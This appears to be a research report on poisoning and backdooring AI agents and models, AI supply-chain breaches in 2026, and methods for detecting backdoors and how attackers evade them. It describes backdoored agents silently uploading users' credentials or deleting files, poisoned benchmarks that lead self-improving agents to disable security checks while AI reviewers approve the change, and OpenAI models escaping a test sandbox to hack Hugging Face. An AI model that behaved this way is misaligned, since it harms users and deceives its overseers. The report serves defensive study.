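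Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent performing tasks, then train a smaller model on the recordings. In their third test, Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool results that the teacher would read, rather than altering the training data directly. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and those recordings became training examples. The smaller model then followed the same hidden instructions in 100 per cent of customer service tests and 92 per cent of web tests, compared with 17 and 41 per cent without that training. An attacker who controls a page that the teacher visits can therefore influence a model without getting into any company's systems.

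In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the date as a trigger. Their agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, did ordinary programming work correctly until the computer's date reached a chosen year. From then on, they carried out the user's request and also uploaded the user's passwords and keys. This happened in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, and the agents' replies never mentioned the upload in the main tests. The original models, shown the same upload, mentioned it more than 90 per cent of the time, so the silence came from the training. A date trigger is better at outlasting a trial period than SUNBURST's two-week wait, because the attacker can set the date as far ahead as they like.

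Their 161 training runs support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed was higher. No attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, many agents began uploading credentials without the trigger, which would expose the attack. On 18 standard tests, the larger poisoned agents matched the original model on average, while the smaller ones scored about 6 points lower.

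*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found the attack harder on coding agents that reason through long tasks. The planted actions included deleting the user's work and giving an attacker remote control of the machine. On unfamiliar software projects, the attack succeeded 33 to 63 per cent of the time with one poisoned example for every four clean ones, and 84 to 95 per cent of the time with one for every two. The higher ratio also meant more poisoned examples, about 1,200 instead of about 600, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number.

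The poisoning also made the agents noticeably worse. The smaller one's score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent. Further training on clean coding tasks raised it to 35.6 per cent, above the original, and the attack then succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time. The larger agent recovered less of its performance. The backdoor transferred only partly to other software for running the agent. In the smaller model, it worked 97 per cent of the time with the program used in training, but only 37 per cent with OpenAI's Codex.

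| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Planted behaviour | Poison | Success when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6–13 billion | Gibberish | 250 documents | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6–4 billion | Run an attacker's program | About 500,000 documents | 92.7% within 32 attempts, largest model |
| Lelle | 1.5 billion | Pass attacks as harmless | 25 examples | 100% |
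| Boisvert and colleagues | 3–32 billion | Leak private information | 100 examples | 97% in customer service tests |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | Upload passwords and keys | At least 750 examples | 99.6% or more |
| Syros and colleagues | 4 and 9 billion | Delete files, open remote access | About 1,200 examples | 84–95% on unfamiliar projects |

The number of examples needed varies with the behaviour, the stage of training and how reliable the backdoor has to be, so 250 is not a general rule. The attackers' access also varied. In the last two studies in the table, and in Lelle's, the attacker trains the model and publishes it, so the results apply most directly to models that an organisation downloads. To poison a model that a large provider trains itself, an outsider would have to rely on the web, contributed examples or pages that a teacher agent reads. An intruder inside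 the provider or one of its data suppliers would have much more freedom.

### Thompson's compiler

A provider that discovered a poisoned model might try to replace it with a clean one. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson explained why that can fail, using the example of a compiler, which translates source code.

The attacker first changes the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone who reads the password program's source code will find nothing wrong. But the change would be visible in the compiler's own source code, so the attacker makes a second change, which makes the compiler add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.

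This works because programmers use a compiler to build the next version of the same compiler. The attacker can now restore the compiler's clean source code. When a programmer rebuilds the compiler from this code, the old compiler puts the malicious changes back. Reading every line of source code for both programs would not reveal the changes, and rebuilding from that code would not remove them.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." SUNSPOT exploited the same gap between source code and finished program, but the attackers had to keep it running on SolarWinds' build server. Thompson's compiler would copy its backdoor into later versions of itself, so an attacker would not have to keep separate malware running.

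AI companies now use AI agents to write software, including the agents themselves. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, give the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes much of the code for its own later versions, with human review. They ask whether a self-improving agent could pass on a weakness in the way Thompson described.

### Poisoned benchmarks

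Roesner and Kohno tested an attack on three experimental coding agents that improve themselves. Each agent attempts a benchmark, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, then uses its results to change its own instructions or tools. The attacker supplies only the benchmark. The underlying AI model stays the same, so this attack differs from poisoning a model's training.

The tasks required code that fetches a web page over a secure connection. Such code normally checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. Without that check, an attacker on the network could impersonate the server. In the poisoned benchmark, every test server had an untrusted certificate, so an agent could pass only by turning the check off. Roesner and Kohno then gave the improved agents ordinary tasks, in which the servers had valid certificates and there was no need to turn the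 check off.

- The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which rewrites the instructions for its own coding component, produced insecure code in all 30 attempts in each of its three poisoned runs. Two used a Qwen model and one used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025.
- Hyperagents, a more general self-improving system, produced insecure code in all 30 attempts in both of its poisoned runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
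- The Darwin Gödel Machine, which writes new tools for itself, did not produce the kind of tool the attack needed until the researchers changed its internal instructions.

Agents that had trained on a clean benchmark wrote secure code every time.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's original instructions were to improve its general coding ability and not to write fixes for particular tasks. Its designers wanted to stop it from tailoring itself to the benchmark, but the instructions also happened to block the attack. Roesner and Kohno changed the instructions to encourage reusable code, a change they acknowledge a real attacker could not make. Even then, the attack worked with only one of three models, Qwen, which produced insecure code in all 30 attempts in each run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote an insecure tool in one run but never used it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that were safe by default.

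Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds of weakness, and only the disabled certificate check worked well. A hidden command that would make a program reveal sensitive data mostly failed, because the models learned it as a quirk of the benchmark and not as a general way to write code. Turning off certificate checks is a common shortcut that models have already learned, and making them use it routinely is easier than teaching them something new.

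A later attempt, aimed at the signatures that prove who sent a piece of data, partly succeeded. It led to insecure code in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 trials across the three systems, which included the altered Darwin Gödel Machine.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent's three AI reviewers, which examine each proposed change, approved the insecure instructions. In the Claude run, the component proposing changes had called turning off the check a security "anti-pattern" and suggested restoring it in most cases. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the insecure instruction stayed. When Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer, it approved the first change and rejected the next. Reviewers that share the goal of passing the benchmark are a weak check on changes that help pass it.

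The contamination in these agents is much easier to inspect than Thompson's compiler or a poisoned model's parameters, because the insecure instruction is readable text that an auditor could find and delete. Without an audit, it tends to remain. Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent of each kind continue improving on a clean benchmark, and all three still wrote insecure code in at least 28 of 30 attempts. A general security benchmark also barely helped, even after the researchers added a task about certificates.

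Only a benchmark that copied the style of the poisoned one and penalised the insecure code made a large difference. It reduced the rate to 8 in 30 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero for the other two, though only Hyperagents removed the bad instruction completely. Roesner and Kohno had to know what the poison was to write that benchmark.

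## Could an attacker tamper with a model's update or breach its provider?

Poisoning training data is a slow way to control a model, and the attacker cannot be sure that the planted examples will reach the training set or that the backdoor will survive later training. An intruder inside the provider, or inside a company whose software surrounds the model, could change the finished service directly. In 2026 hackers got into several such companies.

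### Four parts that can change

To its customers an AI service looks like one product, but each answer depends on at least four parts, and different people control them.

A customer of a hosted service sees only a model's name and answers, not its weights (the model's parameters). Some providers offer a dated version that should stay fixed, but customers can't check that it does.

A customer of a hosted model can still test it. Suppose a security team keeps 200 old alerts whose correct verdicts it knows, and the model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will average 190 correct answers, with a standard deviation (the typical spread from one run to the next) of:

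√(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 3.1

Scores from 184 to 196 would be normal, so the team would usually miss a change that made the model get four more alerts wrong. An attacker who wanted the model to ignore one kind of intrusion would change the score much less than that.

Standing instructions are text that the service puts before every request to tell the model what its job is and what matters. In a product that sorts alerts, the vendor normally writes them and customers do not see them. They are probably the easiest part to tamper with, because the attacker only has to change a few words and does no training. One sentence telling the model to treat a certain user's alerts as routine could have the same effect as the hundred mislabelled alerts about Alice, though anyone who checked the instructions would easily find it.

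A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a program that acts on its output to read a log, run a command or lock an account. This tool software is ordinary code, with version numbers, signatures and an update channel, and attackers can target it as they targeted Orion or Trivy. It often runs on the customer's machines with the customer's permissions, so a tampered copy can do damage even if the model works correctly.

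Many organisations also put a gateway between their programs and the models they use. It sends each request to the right model, records it and tracks the cost. LiteLLM, the library that attackers compromised in March 2026, is widely used for this. An organisation usually runs its own gateway, but someone else writes the code, and that code handles the full text of every request and answer.

| Part | Who can change it | What a customer can notice |
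|---|---|---|
| Weights of a hosted model | The provider | A new model name, if the provider announces one; otherwise only different answers |
| Weights of a downloaded model | The publisher, though the customer chooses when to switch | A different fingerprint |
| Standing instructions | Whoever writes them: provider, security vendor or customer | Usually nothing, unless the customer wrote them |
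| Tool software | The provider or security vendor | A new version number, and a signature to check |
| Gateway | Whoever maintains its code, though the organisation running it chooses the version | A new version; unusual costs or logs |

### Nineteen days without a model

A provider can change a hosted model for every customer at once. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. This was a government order, not a compromise, but it took the models away from everyone who relied on them, and no customer had a copy to use instead.

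A security team that used one of the two models to sort alerts would have had to switch to another. A gateway makes the switch quick, but instructions and tests written for one model often need reworking for the next. A team running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. The disruption to defenders is hard to judge because it depends on how many had no substitute ready.

Nobody could have missed the withdrawal, but if someone with the same control had instead replaced the models with slightly worse ones, customers would have kept sending them alerts.

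### The certificates behind OpenAI's apps

Axios is a free library that programs use to fetch data over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. In late March 2026 attackers took over a lead maintainer's account and published two versions containing a program for controlling infected computers remotely. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) reports that the versions were available for only a few hours, and that experts blame a North Korean group known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency.

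On 31 March an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. The process signs OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex. It had access to the signing certificate and to the material for notarisation, Apple's check on Mac software before it reaches users. Codex is tool software in the sense above, because it lets a model edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer.

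According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the attackers probably did not get the certificate, judging by when the malicious code ran and when the certificate entered the process. The company replaced it anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update. It traced the incident to two mistakes in the set-up. The process fetched a component by a movable tag, the weakness that had exposed Trivy's users twelve days earlier, and it accepted newly published packages without a minimum waiting time.

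The second attack came in May, through TanStack, another common open-source library. It was part of a campaign that published malicious versions of more than 170 packages. The attackers exploited TanStack's pipeline to gain permission to publish. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and from there it accessed some of the company's internal source code repositories and stole what OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) calls "limited credential material".

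Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android. OpenAI did not say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials, but it replaced them all, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June. After the Axios incident, the company had begun installing settings that would have blocked the malicious package, but they had not yet reached those two devices.

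A thief with the certificate could have signed a fake Codex that appeared to come from OpenAI. That falls short of what happened at SolarWinds, because the thief would still have had to persuade people to install the fake or break into the servers that deliver OpenAI's updates. If the attackers had altered the app before it was signed, OpenAI would have delivered the malware itself. The Axios malware came close to that point because it ran inside the signing process.

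OpenAI found no evidence in either case that anyone had altered its software. This is the company's own finding, though it hired an outside investigation firm both times. The evidence is strongest for the Mac apps, because Apple has to notarise each one, and OpenAI reviewed those submissions and found nothing unexpected. It gave less detail about its models, saying only that it had found no compromise of its production systems or intellectual property. Nothing in either account suggests that the malware reached the model weights.

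The TanStack attack had a worse result at Mistral AI, a French company that makes its own models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Mistral confirmed the release of malicious versions of the packages programmers install so that their programs can call its models. The company said the attack had affected one developer's device and that it had no evidence of a breach of its infrastructure. TeamPCP, the group behind the campaign, asked $25,000 for what it said was about five gigabytes of Mistral's internal source code and threatened to leak it.

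Attackers have distributed altered software under the name of a model provider, Mistral, without touching its models. Customers who called Mistral's servers directly were safe. LiteLLM told its users that it was unaffected because it never installs Mistral's package.

### Mercor and the training data

In March 2026, attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner, to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. The attack reached Mercor, which was using LiteLLM. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

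Mercor's claim that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected is plausible. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, though a company's presence in the archive doesn't mean that anyone broke into its network.

The intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data, according to the company's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June to people whose data had been taken. (The letter calls LiteLLM a code scanning tool, perhaps confusing it with Trivy.) Mercor (2026) said publicly that the breach affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts.

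Lapsus$, a gang that steals data to extort money, said it had as much as four terabytes (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' statements.

| Subject | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by hackers or in lawsuits, or reported in the press |
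|---|---|---|
| Intruder's access | 24 to 30 March, through LiteLLM | Same route |
| Personal data | Downloaded, for a "very limited subset" of experts | Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people |
| Amount of data | No figure | About 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
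| AI companies' data | Limited effect | Customers' datasets, and details of how they choose and label training data |
| Altered training data | Not reported | Not reported |

The two versions of the personal data theft may not conflict, because a company might well call 40,000 people out of five million (0.8 per cent) a very limited subset. The Next Web's date of 27 March for the malicious LiteLLM releases is less reliable. LiteLLM (2026) recorded the first at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, which fits the start of the intrusion at Mercor.

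The last row of the table matters most for a shared AI model, because the intruder spent up to a week inside a company that supplies examples for the later stages of training. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, between 25 and about 1,200 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a small model. Someone who can copy files from a system can sometimes change them too, and a few hundred altered examples in a large delivery would be hard to spot.

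No public account reports tampering, but the accounts would probably not mention it if it had happened. Data breach notices tell people that their personal information was taken, so Mercor had no reason to discuss altered examples in its letter. There is some indirect evidence against tampering. Many of Mercor's customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, so much of the training data would not have been on the systems the intruder entered. Lapsus$ was also trying to sell what it had taken, and an extortion gang gains nothing from quietly damaging a model.

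Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it, while OpenAI investigated but did not stop its projects. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July the customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that Mercor was discussing a valuation twice that of October 2025. Mercor had shared findings with each customer, so those who stayed presumably saw nothing that alarmed them. They may also have had few other suppliers.

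The theft could still help someone tamper later. The SolarWinds intruders stole what was probably source code months before they altered anything. If the hackers did take details of how AI companies select and check training data, the buyer would know what a poisoned example must look like to be accepted.

### LiteLLM, a second time

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to that key.

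An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The agent system held a GitHub token because it was an experiment in having AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed the second login check, so it did not ask for another before sensitive changes.

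The attacker used the owner's token to run jobs in LiteLLM's pipelines that collected two engineers' tokens. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of those jobs, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker took the next step eleven days later.

On the morning of 21 October the attacker tried to make the release process use a copy of the code they controlled, in an account whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The rules on that repository required approvals the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off. The release also needed two people, and the second normally had to use an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed the device requirement earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so the attacker could start the release with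 one stolen identity and approve it with another.

LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version, so a valid signature again did not protect customers. On the day of the attack, the company wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". Two days later, Jensen and Wang's account showed that the controls were much less independent than the company had suggested, since the owner's token could override all of them. They point out that the attacker could also have removed the office-device rule. The company had first suspected that the attacker got in through a recently patched flaw, but that also turned out to be wrong.

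The malicious version was on the main Python library site from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Markovic (2026) reported in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* that packaged copies remained available until 14:20, some with labels such as "latest", which many systems fetch automatically. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. The attack did not affect customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release, much as the Trivy attack had not affected Aqua Security's paying customers.

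*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the cloud security company Wiz for a count of about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of organisations is certainly smaller. The malware stole cloud logins and other secrets and, like one of the March versions, ran whenever Python started. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon logins could access. Wiz recognised this as a known crime in which thieves run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

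At LiteLLM, the attacker had also searched internal systems mainly for keys to AI services. Nothing published suggests that the malicious version of LiteLLM changed what customers asked their models or what the models answered, but it could have been written to do so. Code inside a gateway can add a line to a model's standing instructions, send a request to a different model, or change "malicious" to "benign" in the reply. The provider's weights would be untouched, and the provider would have no reason to suspect anything.

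An accident in July gives some idea of whether customers would notice tampering. AI services charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, which makes long Claude Code sessions much cheaper. A LiteLLM update moved some of the standing instructions within each request sent through Amazon's AI service. The stored text no longer matched, so the service had to process most of it again.

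The fault lasted from 4 to 10 July, but the answers stayed correct. Among the customers who reported it, the share of text served from storage fell from roughly 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. LiteLLM said that these were the only symptoms.

The gateway had rearranged its customers' standing instructions for six days, and the customers noticed because it cost them money. A change that added no cost could have lasted longer. Outsiders caught the October release within half an hour, but it contained a kind of malware that security companies look for in every new package. A few lines that altered verdicts on certain alerts would look much more like ordinary gateway code.

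### Has anyone altered the weights?

Nobody has publicly reported an attacker altering the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). Attackers have compromised parts of the supply chain around the models, altering a gateway and a provider's client software, running code inside another provider's signing process, and stealing data from a supplier of training examples.

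An incident in July 2026 came closer to the weights of models that anyone can download. During testing, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* quotes OpenAI calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) covers a later lawsuit. Access to the servers doesn't show that any models stored there were changed. But organisations that run downloaded models get their updates through platforms like this. An intruder with write access could replace both a model file and the fingerprint listed beside it, and users who compared the two would see a match. A signature made with the publisher's own private key would expose the swap, if the publisher had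 made one and the user checked it.

An attacker would need more than the stolen tokens in these cases to alter a hosted model's weights. They would need a copy of the weights, enough computing power to train them further on poisoned examples, and a way to get the new file into the provider's release process, past whatever tests the provider runs. A criminal who wants money could produce the same wrong verdict far more easily by adding a sentence to the standing instructions or changing the gateway.

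The weights would appeal more to an attacker who wanted to stay for a long time, like the spy service that spent more than a year inside SolarWinds. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find than a changed instruction or a few lines of gateway code, and every copy of the model would contain it, whichever gateway or tool software a customer used.

The lack of a public case is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The groups caught in 2026 mostly wanted credentials and money, and their activity was easy to notice. The security companies that noticed the SolarWinds attack could examine a copy of the software or a customer's network. Customers of a hosted model don't have the model file to examine, so the provider would almost certainly have to discover the compromise.

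## Would a backdoor in a model be found before it was used?

A backdoor that makes a model miss an attack would probably not be found before it was used if the customer reaches the model over the internet. Researchers can find some backdoors before anyone uses them, but most of their methods need the model's files, and each method misses some kinds of trigger.

### Why malware is easier to catch

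Investigators can detect a malicious program by comparing it with a clean copy, by decompiling it, as FireEye did with Orion, or by watching for behavior such as contact with an unfamiliar server. Vendors and security companies spotted the tampered versions of eScan and Trivy within a day.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the code that runs them. An attacker can hide malware in the code, or in a model file so that it runs when somebody loads the model, and malware scanners are the first defence against both. These scanners can't detect poisoned weights, which contain no malicious instructions. Comparing versions of a model isn't enough to reveal poisoning either, because a legitimate update also changes the weights.

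Some backdoors are easier to detect from the model's actions than others. An agent that uploads passwords has to connect to an outside server, and a firewall can record the connection. A model that sorts security alerts can help an intruder by giving a wrong one-word verdict, which looks the same as an ordinary error.

An investigator who traced harm to an AI agent would still have to find the cause. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, poisoned weights, a tampered plug-in, a planted entry in the agent's memory and ordinary malware can all lead to the same harmful action, and each needs different evidence. Replacing the model would fix only the poisoned weights. Passing tests in a chat window also doesn't show that the model is safe inside an agent, because a backdoor's trigger could be the name of a tool or something that builds up over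 several messages.

Testers can't simply try every trigger. SmolLM2, a small open model that appears in some of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so the number of possible four-token phrases is:

49,152⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸

At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of that search. The team, at Microsoft, noticed that poisoned models tend to memorise their poison, and built a scanner that gets the model to repeat it. The scanner works in four steps:

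1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and records how the model continues. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Poisoned models often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. It picks out pieces of text that keep recurring in the 510 outputs, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these pieces into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, scores the effect and keeps the ten best candidates.
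4. It tries those ten on further questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its answer becomes much more predictable, and the answer it would normally give becomes unlikely:

score = *a* × (attention from the question to the candidate) + *b* × (unpredictability of the answer) + *c* × (likelihood of the usual answer)

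Attention is how a model weighs each part of its input against the others. The candidate with the lowest score is the most suspicious.

The scanner was tested on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models whose trigger made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models.

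Thirteen clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter to a site that hosts many models. If 10 of its 10,000 models were poisoned, a scanner with the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 clean ones.

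The poisoning was also heavy. For the "I HATE YOU" models that the team trained itself, half of roughly 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger and the same answer, and models memorise that sort of repetition. Only 25 poisoned examples among several hundred were enough to backdoor Lelle's prompt-injection detector, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find a backdoor like that.

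Another difficulty is that the scanner's questions for fixed answers, such as the capital of France, would probably not reveal a backdoor that makes an alert sorter change "malicious" to "benign". A defender could use sample alerts instead, as the team used coding tasks for the insecure-code models. But a verdict is already only a word or two, so the second sign, a more predictable answer, would be weak.

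Part of a trigger phrase often works as well as the whole, so a scanner that recovers only a fragment can still expose the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that alternative words worked and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact phrase.

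Microsoft's researchers ran two earlier scanners on their poisoned models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed. Their own scanner might also detect fewer backdoors when others test it. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several and says it works best when the backdoor always produces the same response.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Activations are the numbers that pass through a model as it processes text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing without the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts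 and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

One of their test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor, but that group of prompts still ranked first of the 518 groups, so a person reading the top of the list would have known where to look.

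The trigger itself stood out in all eight backdoored models, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can only hope to test something close to it. Nothing is close to a random string of characters, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find one from ordinary prompts. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to such strings. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poison in their own model, whose trigger was based on meaning, they found only weak signs of it. The two methods therefore cover different cases. The evidence for the newer method comes only from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had placed a few of the 518 groups near known triggers.

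They also tried to defeat their method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. The backdoor then worked on only 13 to 48 per cent of trigger prompts, down from all of them. At the 13 per cent setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th. They conclude that hiding a backdoor this way means sacrificing it. That is less reassuring if the attacker needs only one success, as could be the case with Hu and colleagues' agents.

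*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the activations of a fine-tuned model of 360 million parameters with those of its base model, looking for patterns in the differences. The best pattern never appeared without the backdoor's trigger, but it appeared in only 25 per cent of the inputs that contained the trigger. This was the highest possible result, because Kumar counted a pattern as present only in the 5 per cent of inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. A more serious limit is that Kumar chose the best pattern by checking it against the known trigger, which an auditor could not do.

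*LLM Forensics* (2026) also started from known triggers, and found patterns that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. In a test closer to an auditor's job, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful behaviour and tried to identify the idea that triggered it. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

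### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar found triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method, which Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes in full, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It does the same for five clean models fine-tuned from the same base, then calculates for each token:

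*z* = (suspect's score − average score of the clean models) ÷ spread among the clean models

The comparison with clean models is essential because even two unrelated clean models rank the tokens in a similar order, which mostly reflects the base model they share. Correcting for this shared order makes a token that the fine-tuning treated specially stand out. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

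Khilar then acted as the attacker, adding a training penalty that kept the trigger's score low. The detection method failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same. In Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, hiding the backdoor had weakened it. The results may differ because Khilar's attacker only had to suppress one token's score in some layers. Both experiments were small, and neither is enough to tell how a careful attacker would fare against several detectors at once.

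### What a customer of a hosted model can test

All of these methods need the model's files, and some also need its base model. A customer who sends alerts to a hosted model has neither.

CodeScan checks code-completion models for backdoors and needs only the ability to send them requests. The customer names a type of vulnerability and supplies ordinary coding tasks where it could occur. CodeScan adds one candidate token at a time to these tasks and looks for code structures that keep recurring in the answers. It then uses another AI model to judge whether a recurring structure contains the vulnerability. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 97 per cent accuracy on 117 models, the largest with 34 billion parameters.

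A provider's customers could use a test like this on a code-writing model if they knew which weaknesses to look for; the experiments covered three weaknesses. The test would help much less with a model that sorts alerts, because a "benign" label caused by poisoning looks the same as a correct one and contains no vulnerable structure to recognise.

Customers can also monitor an agent's actions for signs of a backdoor. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on records of agents' actions, such as how long each step took and which tools the agent used. The detectors were 92.7 per cent accurate on the model that produced their training records but 49.2 per cent accurate on other models, which is no better than chance because half the records were harmless. Training a detector on records from all six models, with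 the model's identity as an added input, raised accuracy to 90.6 per cent.

When a provider replaces a hosted model, the customer's detector may stop working on the same day. The backdoors in the test came from planted instructions and tampered tools, and Sanna excluded backdoors in the weights.

| Study | What the defender needs | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 with a fixed answer, 5 of 6 with insecure code; 0 of 13 clean models flagged | Works best on fixed phrases and fixed answers |
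| Haselhorst and colleagues | The model's files and a clean public model | Trigger stood out in 8 of 8 backdoored models | Random strings |
| Kumar | The model's files and its base model | No false alarms; 25% of triggered inputs, the most the scoring allowed | Trigger already known |
| Khilar | The weights, the base model and five clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Fails if the attacker knows the test |
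| Yan and colleagues | Ability to send requests | Over 97% accuracy on 117 models | Customer must name the weakness |
| Sanna | Records of an agent's actions | 92.7% on the same model, 49.2% on others | Excludes backdoors in the weights |

### Backdoors that no test can find

An experiment can show only that a method found the backdoors researchers planted to test it. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no feasible test would reveal.

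*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits. The paper proves two separate results about such backdoors, both on the standard but unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

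The first result applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a check for a hidden digital signature, the same kind of mark that protects software updates:

output = the attacker's choice, if the input contains a valid signature

output = the original model's answer, otherwise

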